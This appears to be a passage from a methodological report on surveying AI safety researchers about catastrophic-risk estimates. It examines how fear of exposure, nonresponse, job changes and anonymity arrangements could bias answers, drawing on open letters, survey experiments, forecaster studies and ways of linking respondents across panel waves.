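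The most direct account of someone adjusting their stated probabilities comes from a commenter on Bensinger's 2021 survey. The commenter suspected that people in the field felt pressure to avoid giving high probabilities in public so as not to seem weird, and had noticed the effect personally. In two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers, the commenter had unintentionally given probabilities for very powerful AI within ten years that later seemed uncharacteristically low. In an August 2020 survey, which the commenter remembered as anonymized, they felt uneasy about answering 65% to questions where respected colleagues would probably say 10%, but gave their true figures anyway.

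This is one person's recollection, but unlike the stories about contracts, it concerns the numbers themselves. It also suggests that someone may shade an estimate in conversation and still answer a survey candidly.

The reader who had compared Bensinger's results with about 15 earlier estimates pointed out a problem with the theory. If people understate their estimates when their names are attached, anonymized surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements. Bensinger's results were higher than most of the earlier estimates. But three of those estimates came from anonymized surveys (one at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and the August 2020 survey), and all three were notably lower than Bensinger's. The first commenter replied that only the 2020 survey was a fair comparison, because the 2008 survey was so old and AI Impacts' respondents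 reasoned quite differently.

A member of the team behind the 2020 survey then reported that its 75 respondents put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 23% on average, with a median of 10%. Bensinger's 44 respondents gave an average of about 40% and a median of 30% for a catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The 2020 question also included deliberate misuse, so its answers should have been higher.

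Both surveys kept names out of their results, so fear of publicity is a poor explanation for why Bensinger's results were higher than those from 2020. Participants in the discussion had several better explanations. The 2020 survey asked respondents to choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers look normal. His own survey let people enter any number. The surveys also reached different people. Of those who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. The difference in results therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that people understate their estimates in public.

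Bensinger also raised the possibility of pressure in the other direction. Respondents might have known that he worked at MIRI and that he considered the risk high, and might have wanted to agree with him. Their answers were confidential but not anonymous, so he could see who had written what.

The 17 people who left their affiliation blank gave an average of 45% on the question about AI systems not doing what was intended, while the 22 who named an employer other than MIRI gave 28%. Fear could explain this difference, if people with high estimates preferred to hide where they worked, but so could the presence of MIRI staff among those who left their affiliation blank. The five who named MIRI gave an average of 80%, and Bensinger had invited about 12 other people there. If five or six of the blank forms came from MIRI staff with similar views, that would account for the whole difference.

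People may also shade their answers for reasons unrelated to their own interests. Bensinger suggested that some researchers keep high estimates to themselves because public alarm could speed up a race between developers or lead to badly designed regulation. Others might exaggerate to get regulation sooner. Anonymity does not make either group more candid, because they are trying to influence the published average, not to protect themselves.

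LEAP's prizes for accuracy are a partial remedy, since forecasters who misstate their beliefs can expect to earn less. The prizes work for questions that will be resolved within a few years, but they cannot work for human extinction because nobody would be alive to award them.

### Who signs, and under what name

Public statements by employees offer a rough test of how much people fear exposure. On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The site listed 1,171 signers at one point. There were more than 1,200 by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and the blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

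Signers could withhold their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a plain-text copy of the first day's list by the GitHub user akrolsmir, counts 1,134 signers, 267 of whom appear only as "Anonymous" with an employer. Seventy signers also left a public comment. The organizers verified the signers' identities, according to Huxiu's Chinese news report *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). If so, the 267 gave their names to the organizers but withheld them from the public, roughly as respondents to a confidential survey do.

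The statement was relatively safe to sign. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI signed it, and Huxiu quotes posts in which both companies supported it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noted that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Signing therefore shows that someone will publicly support preparations to slow AI down, but not that they would publicly put the risk of extinction at 40%.

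Two other letters were more critical of the signers' employers. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI called on their companies' leaders to keep refusing certain military uses of AI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that over 450 people had signed, all verified as current employees. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reported that Amazon employees had warned their management in late 2025 about the effects of the company's AI plans on democracy, jobs and the environment.

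| Statement | Signers | Names withheld | Relation to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | 24% | Anthropic and OpenAI in support |
| Google and OpenAI letter, February 2026 | over 450 | about 50% | Pressure on both companies over military AI |
| Amazon letter, late 2025 | over 1,000 | all | Criticism of the company's AI plans |

More signers withheld their names when the letter was more critical of their employer, as one would expect if they feared retaliation. But three letters is a small sample, the companies differ, most of the Amazon signers were probably not AI researchers, and the organizers may have had different rules about names.

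The signers from Meta do not fit the pattern. Huxiu reports that on the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a post opposing the ideas behind it. Yet at least 50 of Meta's 62 signers on akrolsmir's list gave their names, a higher share than in the list as a whole. Some may have signed before they saw the post, and seeing that Meta's chief scientist had signed may have reassured them.

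Sofia Liguori is also on the list, with Google as the employer. The engineer worried about a lawsuit for criticizing Google, but was willing to support a public statement about the pace of AI while still working there. This gives survey teams a reason to separate questions about AI from questions about the respondent's employer, and perhaps to leave out the employer questions if they don't need them. A few pointed questions about management could make people more guarded in the rest of the questionnaire.

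### People who do not answer

Fear can distort a survey's results by keeping some people from responding, even if everyone who responds is candid. Suppose half of the 2,000 people in the invented field put the risk at 10% and the other half at 30%, so the true average is 20%. If 500 people from the less worried half respond but only 300 from the more worried half do, the average of the 800 answers is 17.5%.

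Participation in LEAP was uneven. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invited experts but 8% of respondents, so they were about 40% as likely to respond as everyone else. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents, so they were more than twice as likely to respond as others. Murphy and colleagues define these ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

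Murphy and colleagues corrected for both imbalances by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups and less to those of overrepresented ones. Their results hardly changed. This is reassuring for LEAP's forecasts of AI progress and adoption, but weighting could change risk estimates more, since the groups may differ more on risk. The correction also works only if the laboratory staff who respond think like those who do not. If the most worried employees do not respond, counting each laboratory employee who does about twice will not make up for the missing answers.

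Whether that is a problem depends on why laboratory staff respond less often, and fear is only one possible reason. They may be too busy for a long survey every month, and LEAP's payments are small relative to a laboratory salary. Losing busy people would do the survey limited harm if they held the same views as their colleagues, but the people busiest with the newest models also know the most about them. Employers may also restrict participation in outside surveys. A survey could then lose most of a company's staff, whatever their views, and its results would depend on which companies had such rules.

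The participation figures fit all three explanations. A survey team could learn more by asking people who decline to pick a reason on a very short form, although someone who is afraid to answer the survey may not admit it there. The team could also compare response rates between companies with different rules, and send a two-minute version to people who ignored the long one. If laboratory staff answer the short version as often as anyone else, workload was probably the main obstacle.

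### When a change of job looks like a change of mind

A survey that measures opinion once has to worry about how large the bias is. A panel has to worry about whether it changes. Let r be the estimate a person reports, b the person's belief, and s the bias, all in percentage points. Then

r = b + s

and the change between two waves is

Δr = Δb + Δs

If the bias is the same both times, Δs is zero and the reported change equals the true one, even though both reported estimates are wrong. If the bias changes, the survey records a change of opinion that may not have happened. The following table shows four invented respondents whose true estimate of the risk in the first wave is 30%. In this example, working at a laboratory lowers a person's reported estimate by 15 points, and working at an organization where colleagues expect alarm raises it by 10.

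| Respondent | First wave: belief, bias, report | Second wave: belief, bias, report | Reported change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at a laboratory | 30, −15, 15 | 30, −15, 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays and becomes more worried | 30, −15, 15 | 40, −15, 25 | +10 | +10 |
| Leaves a laboratory for a neutral job | 30, −15, 15 | 30, 0, 30 | +15 | 0 |
| Moves from an alarmed organization to a laboratory | 30, +10, 40 | 30, −15, 15 | −25 | 0 |

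The second respondent never gives their true estimate, but the survey still measures the change in it exactly. The third appears to have doubled their estimate, but their answer changed only because they changed jobs.

A few such people are enough to affect the result. If 48 of the 480 who answer both waves have left a laboratory in between, and each reports a jump of 15 points, the average rises by 1.5 points although nobody has changed their mind. If 24 leave laboratories and another 24 join them, and the joiners' answers fall by 15 points, the average doesn't change, but the individual changes have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The survey team linked the answers to detect individual changes, so it would report movement in both directions.

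The bias can also change for a whole group even if nobody changes jobs. Google's announcement that it would not enforce its clause against former employees may have made some of them more willing to speak. Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for *Pacing the Frontier* may have made it more acceptable to express concern at both companies. If a panel had one wave in June 2026 and the next in December, both events would fall between them, and the survey team could not easily tell whether respondents had become more worried or just felt freer to say so. The same problem arises if the team changes its own privacy promise between waves.

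The cancellation also depends on how people shade their answers. Someone who believes the risk is 5% cannot report 15 points less. If people instead report half of what they believe, a rise in their belief from 10% to 20% appears in the survey as a rise from 5% to 10%, which is half the change in percentage points but the same ratio.

One precaution is to ask in every wave whether respondents have changed employers, and to report separately on those who have not. In the example, 432 of the 480 people have not. Job changes help to identify people, so a yes-or-no question is safer than asking for the names of both employers.

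Leaving out the people who moved can also hide real changes of opinion. Liguori's views about Google's contracts hardened over more than a year before the resignation, and researchers who become alarmed about AI may leave their jobs for that reason. Their estimates would jump partly because their views had changed and partly because they were freer to state them, and two waves of answers cannot show how much each contributed. If growing worry makes people quit, the results for those who stay will understate how much the field's opinion has changed.

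## What anonymity does to answers, in experiments and in other expert panels

A survey team can offer respondents privacy by making their answers confidential or anonymous, but it cannot change their employment contracts or their funders' opinions. Experiments comparing degrees of privacy have mostly involved students, patients and members of the public. More privacy usually made little difference to how many people took part, but its effect on their answers ranged from nothing measurable to very large.

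### Whether people take part

*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the experiments available at the time to test whether stronger assurances of confidentiality improve survey response. In general they did not, but when the questions were sensitive, assurances improved response slightly.

A more recent review, *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, includes one postal trial with 25,000 participants in which an assurance of confidentiality raised the odds of responding by a third. In the invented survey, the same effect would raise the response rate from 40% to 47%, or 140 more people. The effect would probably be smaller among AI safety researchers, most of whom would expect confidentiality without being told.

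Privacy assurances can also discourage people from taking part in surveys. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* (Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, 1990) describes three German experiments on surveys with harmless titles. In the first, 159 students read about a planned survey of student life. Some read nothing about privacy, some read one sentence promising anonymity, and some received a longer explanation with a leaflet on data protection. The more privacy information students received, the fewer agreed to take part.

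The second experiment, with 48 students, tested why. Students who received the leaflet expected more very personal questions and thought their data more likely to fall into the wrong hands. Apparently they assumed that nobody would promise so much protection without a reason. The single sentence had no such effect.

In the third experiment, Hippler and colleagues wrote to residents of a small town. Of those they could reach, 42% agreed to take part if the letter did not mention privacy and 22% if it came with the leaflet. But people who agreed despite the leaflet were more likely to return the questionnaire, so the final response rates were 26% and 19%. With about 60 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

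Hippler and colleagues recommend explicit assurances only for sensitive topics, where respondents are already worried, but their experiments did not test that part of the advice. It seems reasonable for AI risk, since a researcher with a nervous employer already knows that answering could cause problems. A questionnaire that asks only when machines will reach some benchmark is closer to the German surveys, and a long privacy statement could make answering it seem riskier than it is.

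Some people will not believe a promise of confidentiality. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, lists focus groups and other small studies by about 20 research teams in which participants doubted or did not understand that census answers stay confidential. Focus groups cannot show how common such doubts are. The law protects census answers, and the bureau has a good record of keeping them private, but a new survey team has neither advantage.

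Respondents may also notice the code that links their answers across waves. The closest experiment on this point is Perneger, Cullati and colleagues (2014), *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, which sent 1,100 doctors and nurses in Geneva a questionnaire about regrets over patient care. The return envelopes were numbered, and the cover letter said the numbers were only for tracking responses and avoiding unnecessary reminders. When an unusual number of people refused, the team drew 500 more names from the same randomly ordered lists and sent them unnumbered envelopes.

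Among eligible people, 30.3% of those who received a numbered envelope completed the survey and 23.1% explicitly refused. Among those who didn't receive one, 35.0% completed it and 17.5% explicitly refused. The group without numbered envelopes received its questionnaires two months later, so something else may have changed in between. Perneger and colleagues pooled this result with six earlier experiments on health surveys and estimate that numbering lowers the response rate by 2.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.4).

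In the invented field of 2,000 people, 2.4 points is 48 people. If the 800 who answer give an average risk estimate of 20% and the 48 who stay away would have given 40%, including the 48 would raise the average to only about 21%. A code used to track someone for years may deter more people than a number on one envelope, but the topic probably matters more than either. Fewer than a third of the eligible doctors and nurses completed the survey about regrets, while other recent surveys at the same hospital typically reached 50% to 60%.

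Money also had a larger effect than privacy in a randomized trial by Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*. They wrote to 324 male US veterans who had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. The least private questionnaire had an identifying code on its front page. In a second version, the code was only on the envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. In the most private version, neither the questionnaire nor the envelope had a code, and veterans mailed a coded postcard separately to show that they had responded.

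The response rates were 56%, 63% and 62%, and the differences could be due to chance. Of the veterans who received $20, 68% responded, compared with 53% of those who received $10. The cash came with the first questionnaire, so paying people created no record of who had answered. An online survey could do the same by sending a gift code to everyone on the invitation list, although people who never respond would get one too.

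### What people report when they do answer

The largest effect of anonymity comes from an experiment on cheating. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates, some of whom answered anonymously and others confidentially. The researchers had independent evidence of whether 79 of these students had cheated. Among those who had cheated, 25% admitted it when answering confidentially and 74% when answering anonymously.

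The experiment is unusually informative because Ong and Weiss could check the answers, but it was small. Even if all 79 students had cheated and half were in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points either way. The students were also asked about misconduct that their university might punish, whereas a risk estimate is an opinion, and a respondent can defend 5% or 50% without admitting to any wrongdoing. So the result is more relevant to questions about whether respondents have broken a confidentiality agreement or concealed a safety problem than to their risk estimates.

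In most other studies nobody knows the true answers, so researchers usually treat more admissions as a sign of more honesty, which can be misleading, as Murdoch and colleagues show. They asked the veterans about sexual abuse, among other things, and the share reporting it ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% across the three versions. The version with the coded envelope produced the most reports, but if privacy had simply made the men more candid, the version with the separate postcard should have.

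Murdoch and colleagues think the versions may have attracted different people. An anonymous survey might reassure abused men who would otherwise stay away, which would make the sample more representative, or it might attract so many of them that they become overrepresented. Similarly, if an anonymous survey about AI risk produced higher estimates than a confidential one, respondents might have been more candid, or more of the worried researchers might have taken part.

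Murdoch and colleagues put a short code on each questionnaire for a few facts from the benefits files, such as age group and branch of service. They could then tell what kinds of veterans had responded, but not which individuals, because each combination could apply to a great many people. A team surveying AI safety researchers could similarly label its links "company" or "university" and compare response rates. But it should tell respondents about the label. Murdoch and colleagues disguised theirs as part of a return address, and an AI researcher who found a hidden code in a supposedly anonymous survey would be unlikely to trust the team again.

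Some of the benefit of privacy comes from removing the interviewer. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) cites a comparison by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau of telephone and online surveys about grades. By telephone, 83% falsely denied having had a poor grade average, compared with 62% online. AI researchers already answer online, so their surveys have this benefit, but the 62% shows that false answers can still be common without an interviewer.

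Complete anonymity can also make answers worse. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues tested this in three studies of college students, published in 2012 as *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*. Anonymous students sometimes admitted to more undesirable things, but their reports were consistently less accurate. They also put less effort into answering when nobody could hold them responsible for a careless answer.

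This finding probably carries over to AI risk estimates better than the result on cheating does, because estimating the probability of a catastrophe takes effort. Someone who rushes may type 10% because it is a convenient number. Carelessness is especially damaging in a panel, because if the same person types 10% in one wave and 20% in the next without much thought, the team will record a doubling of concern. A team that knows who answered can also ask whether an entry of 0.5 meant half of one percent or 50%, which isn't possible in an anonymous survey. But researchers may care more about questions in their own field than students care about questions in a laboratory, so anonymity may have less effect on how carefully researchers answer.

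### How large the bias usually is

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) gives a broader estimate of how much people misreport. It collects 264 list experiments from 92 papers, spanning 30 years, all on topics where researchers had expected people to misreport. In a list experiment, respondents reveal only how many statements on a list apply to them, and researchers use those counts to estimate the share of people who hold a sensitive opinion or have done something sensitive. The paper compares that share with the share who admit it when asked directly, and uses the difference as an estimate of sensitivity bias.

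| Topic | Expected distortion | Average bias, in points | Range expected to hold half of true biases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14 | 5 to 24 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | −8 | −14 to −3 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Overstated | +7 | 0 to 13 | 10 |
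| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | 1 to 7 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | −5 to 2 | 12 |

*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports an average bias of 3.5 points across all the topics where researchers expected people to understate something, and 12 points where they expected people to overstate something. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias for prejudice. Respondents may hold the views they report, or the list experiments may not have made them feel safe enough to report anything else.

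List experiments are imprecise, and Blair and colleagues caution that their data can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most topics, but not smaller ones. Their results still suggest that researchers often expect more misreporting than they find. The evidence of bias is strongest for questions about authoritarian governments, which can imprison people for their answers.

A bias of −8 means that the share of respondents who admit to something is eight percentage points too low, not that the average risk estimate is eight points too low. Suppose 8% of AI safety researchers believe the risk is 30% but report 15%, and everybody else is candid. The average estimate then falls by only 1.2 points. For it to fall by 5 points, a third of the field would have to understate their estimates by that much. A fair amount of dishonesty could therefore have little effect on a survey's average,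 but it would seriously distort the results on how many researchers hold each view.

Blair and colleagues argue that a respondent's answer is biased only if four conditions hold. The respondent must have in mind someone who might care about the answer, such as an interviewer, a spouse, an employer or the government. The respondent must also think that this person could find out the answer at least approximately, know which answer the person would prefer, and expect bad consequences from giving a different one.

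The second condition may not hold for an ordinary member of the public answering a national survey, since their boss will never see the file and could not find them in it. An employee of a small AI safety organization has more reason to worry, because their manager may be able to find their row in the data. The third condition is less certain to hold at companies that discuss the dangers of AI openly. A respondent who does not know what the manager wants to hear has no obvious way to shade the answer to please them.

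Misreporting in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. Suppose 400 respondents work where alarm is unwelcome and report 10 points less than they believe, while another 400 work where colleagues expect alarm and report 10 points more. The average would be correct even though all 800 answers were wrong. Most of the studies that Blair and colleagues collected assumed that everyone misreports in the same direction, which is reasonable for vote selling but not for AI risk. A small average bias in a survey of this field would therefore be weak evidence that people answered candidly, and a better test would examine each employer separately.

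### Economic forecasters with and without their names

Like AI safety researchers, professional economic forecasters are a small group who know each other's views and whose employers care what they say in public. Unlike the general public, they are also tempted to give unusual forecasts to get attention.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modeled this temptation. In their model, all forecasters have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. An employer pays for accuracy and also for the publicity that comes from being right, which a forecaster must share with everybody who made the same forecast. Expected pay for a forecast x is

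E(pay) = w − s(μ − x)² + b · P · f(x) / n(x)

Here w is a constant, μ is the average expected outcome, f(x) is the probability that x turns out to be correct, n(x) is the number of people forecasting x, and P is the value of the publicity. s and b are the weights the employer puts on accuracy and publicity.

If forecasters are paid only for accuracy, b is zero and they all forecast μ. If they are paid only for publicity, s is zero and they spread out until f(x)/n(x) is the same for every forecast. Suppose 100 forecasters all assign probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to growth of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. They would all forecast 3% if paid only for accuracy, but if paid only for publicity, 10 would forecast 1%, 20 would forecast 2%, and so on in proportion to the probabilities. The survey would then show wide disagreement even though the forecasters all hold the same beliefs about growth.

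Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that names its forecasters and honors the most accurate one at an annual dinner. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to the average forecast. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest from it, even though it was more accurate than nearly every forecaster. This fits the model, but independent forecasters may also use different methods or enjoy disagreeing.

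Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* reports a similar pattern in a survey published in *Business Week*. As forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. Lamont's explanation is that they use forecasts to influence what others think of their ability.

Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, looked for the same pattern in a different survey and got the opposite result. Two research associations started that survey as a quarterly project in 1968 (*Twenty-Two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys*, 1992), and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it. Stark suggests that a difference in method between the surveys could explain both results. An obvious candidate is whether readers can see who made each forecast.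 *Business Week* printed names next to forecasts, while the Philadelphia bank publishes each forecaster's answers under a number that stays the same across surveys and thanks most of the forecasters by name in a separate list.

If this explanation is right, forecasters exaggerated when readers could see their names and stopped when readers could not, even though the survey team still knew who they were. That would be encouraging for a panel of AI safety researchers, because hiding names from the public would remove much of the distortion without giving up linkage. But forecasters were not randomly assigned to the two surveys. Those who want publicity have a reason to choose the survey that prints names, and the surveys may differ in other ways that affect the forecasts.

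Some odd patterns in forecasts have causes other than concern about reputation. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters revise their forecasts too much, and that people who do not call themselves professionals do the same, though they presumably have less of a reputation to protect. In a panel on AI risk, some large jumps between waves could likewise be honest overreactions to recent news, which privacy would not prevent.

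The incentives also differ, because a researcher can get attention for an extreme estimate of AI risk as soon as it is public, without having to be proved right. This could push named estimates away from the average, while fear of looking foolish pushes them toward it. Public and anonymous estimates might therefore be the same on average even if many people changed their answers. For questions that do resolve, such as those in LEAP, a prize for the single best forecaster encourages people to take unusual positions, while payment in proportion to each person's accuracy does not.

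The Survey of Professional Forecasters is still the closest working precedent for a panel of AI safety researchers that publishes data linking each person's answers over time. It publishes each forecaster's answers under a consistent pseudonym, so readers can follow a forecaster from quarter to quarter. But it also publishes a list of participants' names, which narrows down who each pseudonym could be, and a client who receives an economist's forecasts could compare them with the published answers to identify the economist. An economist loses little if identified, since selling forecasts is usually part of the job. The survey's long life shows that busy professionals will put up with this arrangement, but it has not been tested with people who could lose their jobs over an answer.

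### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Publishing names can also change what experts say to one another. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had long recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Most members believed staff then erased the tapes. In the fall of 1993 they learned staff had kept transcripts since 1976, and the committee agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it.

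In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage used the transcripts to record whether members voiced disagreement with the chairman's interest rate proposals. Members did so less often after 1993, despite the five-year delay before transcripts were published.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat, in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), used software to analyze the topics and style of members' statements. They compared new members with more experienced ones, since newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Publication made newcomers more disciplined when discussing the economy, where they covered more topics and used more data, but more conformist when debating policy. Hansen and colleagues estimated how much members influenced later discussion and concluded that the gain in discipline was larger than the loss from conformity.

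The two effects resemble, in reverse, what Lelkes and colleagues found when anonymous students took less care. But the committee's members were speaking in front of their chairman, whom they might persuade or annoy, whereas a survey respondent fills in a number without an audience. The drop in open dissent is therefore a better guide to group discussions, or to surveys that show respondents each other's answers, than to private questionnaires. The discipline effect could also appear in a questionnaire, especially in written reasons, if respondents know that somebody will read them.

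The comparison between new and experienced committee members is probably the most useful for AI safety. Most AI safety researchers are fairly new and are still building their reputations. If they respond to publicity as the new members did, a plan to publish named answers, even years later, would change the answers of much of the field.

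## Linking waves through a key holder or through codes respondents make

If publicity changes what experts say, a survey team has good reason to keep names from as many people as possible, including its own analysts. It can give the names to a key holder, who assigns each researcher a lasting code and never sees the answers. This allows the team to link nearly every respondent's answers across waves, but respondents have to trust the key holder. Alternatively, the team can ask respondents to recreate their own codes in each wave. This leaves no list to steal, but people make mistakes, and in a small field their colleagues may be able to work out their codes.

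### What the key holder and the analysts know

In the invented survey of 2,000 researchers, the procedure has seven steps:

| Step | What the key holder learns | What the analysts learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team draws up the invitation list and gives it to the key holder | 2,000 names and addresses | The same names |
| 2. The key holder gives each person a random code | Which code belongs to whom | Nothing |
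| 3. The key holder emails each person a link that contains the code | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 4. 800 people answer on a website that only the analysts can read | Nothing new | 800 codes with answers |
| 5. The analysts send back the codes that people have used, for reminders and payments | Who took part | Nothing new |
| 6. A year later the key holder sends links with the same codes, and 480 of the 800 answer | Who took part again | Two sets of answers for 480 codes |
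| 7. The key holder destroys the list | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The codes must be random, because the analysts could recompute any code derived from an email address.

Some website settings can undo the separation of names from answers. Many survey programs let people reopen a questionnaire through their personal link. The key holder has everyone's link and could read the answers that way, so the website should never show saved answers to someone who returns. The team should also turn off any recording of IP addresses, which can reveal where a respondent works. To withdraw, a respondent writes to the key holder, who gives the analysts only the code, so they can delete the row without learning whose it was.

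The key holder should come from outside the field, because anyone who works in AI safety will know many of the respondents and may share an employer or funder with the analysts. Staff at a university data office or a survey company have less reason to be curious about how a particular person answered.

Other panels divide the work in similar ways. *Changes in Japanese Junior High School Students' Sense of Coherence* describes a panel in which each student had a random six-digit number and one person at each school kept the list of names and numbers locked away. Keeping a separate list at each school also limits the damage from a theft, since one stolen list exposes only that school's students.

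Pew Research Center uses an outside firm, Ipsos, for its American Trends Panel. The privacy terms allow Ipsos to collect members' names and addresses, and Ipsos also asks members about topics such as health, income and education. A firm in this position can keep names from the researchers who analyze the answers. But if it also runs the questionnaire, it has both the names and the answers, so respondents have to trust the firm instead of the researchers.

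### Theft, collusion and the end of the list

A thief who steals only the key holder's list learns who took part but not what anyone answered. That still weakens anonymity, because it narrows the candidates for each record from 2,000 people to 800. A thief who steals only the analysts' file can try to identify people from their employer, role and tenure, just as the analysts could. Someone with both can match all 800 sets of answers to names within seconds.

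The key holder and the analysts could also do this on purpose. Nothing technical stops them, so the protection depends on a written agreement, separate employers and separate computer systems. If each side has a 2% chance of a break-in each year and the two risks are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.04%. If both sides keep their files with one cloud provider, under accounts that the same administrator can open, that chance could be close to 2%.

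If the analysts release individual answers under the original codes, anyone who has the key holder's list of names and codes can identify every respondent. The analysts should replace the codes with new random numbers before releasing anything.

In *CANDIDATE*, Sandnes (2021) presents a tool for linking participants between sessions, and would rather avoid such lists because a leak compromises everybody on them. Sandnes also suggests a simple test, which is that data are not truly anonymous if the team could still find and delete one person's data on request. A panel with a key holder fails this test for as long as the list exists, so the team should describe the answers as confidential rather than anonymous.

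The team should decide when to destroy the list before it sends the first invitation. Otherwise someone can always argue for keeping it in case another wave is wanted. The team could set a fixed term, such as four annual waves, after which the key holder has three months to settle payments and then deletes everything, including backups, payment records and the sent invitations, each of which contains a name and a code. Once the list is gone, it cannot leak and no court can order anyone to hand it over. But nobody can add another wave, and respondents can no longer withdraw. Deleting the list also doesn't protect someone whose job history and sequence of estimates are unique.

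### How PhilPapers followed the same philosophers

A survey of academic philosophers is a precedent of about the right size. In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, invited just over 2,000 philosophers in 99 departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 did. It asked the same questions again in 2020, along with many new ones.

The 2009 PhilPapers survey stored answers in one database and names and email addresses in another, but it had no separate key holder, and the same three-person team could in principle access both. PhilPapers told respondents this and warned them that "informed observers may be able to make inferences about individuals" from the published statistics, for instance if nobody at an institution accepted a certain view. Respondents could skip any question that worried them.

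People entered the 2020 survey through an emailed invitation link or a PhilPapers account, according to *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey is here* (Bourget, 2020). The links and accounts, together with the names stored in 2009, presumably let the team recognize people who had answered before. The team told the 2020 respondents that it would keep their answers for possible follow-up surveys. The 2009 FAQ had listed several uses of the data but not linking it to a later survey. A team that plans to link answers should tell respondents so in the first wave.

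PhilPapers compares the two years in several ways, including between comparable departments and among the same people, and the results can differ. The share of philosophers who accept a priori knowledge (roughly, knowledge that does not depend on experience) rose from 71.1% to 74.8% at comparable departments but fell from 73.9% to 71.5% among those who answered both times. Younger philosophers who joined the profession after 2009 may explain part of the difference. Chance may also explain some of it, because the published percentages imply that about 337 people answered both surveys, so the fall amounts to eight philosophers.

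Most of the net shifts among these people were below two percentage points, which the organizers took as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. But changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, so a panel on AI risk should also publish how many people moved each way, in groups large enough that no individual can be identified.

### Codes that respondents rebuild

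With self-generated codes, the team emails the same link to all 2,000 people. Respondents first answer a few questions about stable private facts, and the website combines the answers into a code. The plan for *An investigation of psychological responses to COVID-19 in Irish healthcare workers* uses four facts: the first letter of the mother's first name, the number of older brothers, the month of birth and the first letter of the respondent's middle name. Someone with a mother called Mary, one older brother, a July birthday and the middle name James gets the code M-1-07-J. A year later, they answer the four questions again and should get the same code.

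The analysts see codes and answers but do not know who responded, so they cannot send reminders only to people who have not answered, or pay respondents by name. They also cannot stop someone from answering twice or passing the link to an outsider, unless they add something like the cryptographic tokens that some surveys use. No list connects codes to names, but anyone who knows the facts a respondent used to make a code can rebuild it.

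The best-known test is by Kearney, Hopkins and colleagues (1984), in *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data*. They linked 92% of school students' cases after a month and 78% after a year, with very few wrong links. The one-year rate is assumed for the invented survey, where it leaves 374 of 480 pairs linked.

In *Matching Anonymous Pre-Posttests Using Subject-Generated Information*, McGloin, Holcomb and Main (1996) used a separate system of anonymous stickers to check whether respondents' codes linked the right questionnaires. Among 745 students, the codes matched 75.2% of the pairs correctly, left 22.1% unmatched and matched 2.7% wrongly.

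University students do about as well. Direnga, Timmermann and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Application of Self-Generated Identification Codes (SGICs) for Matching Longitudinal Data*, used such codes to match 76% of 715 tests to a test taken about three months earlier. They had previously matched only 72% with official student numbers, and they suspect that some students withheld or falsified those numbers. Some students also took only one of the two tests, so neither method could have matched every test.

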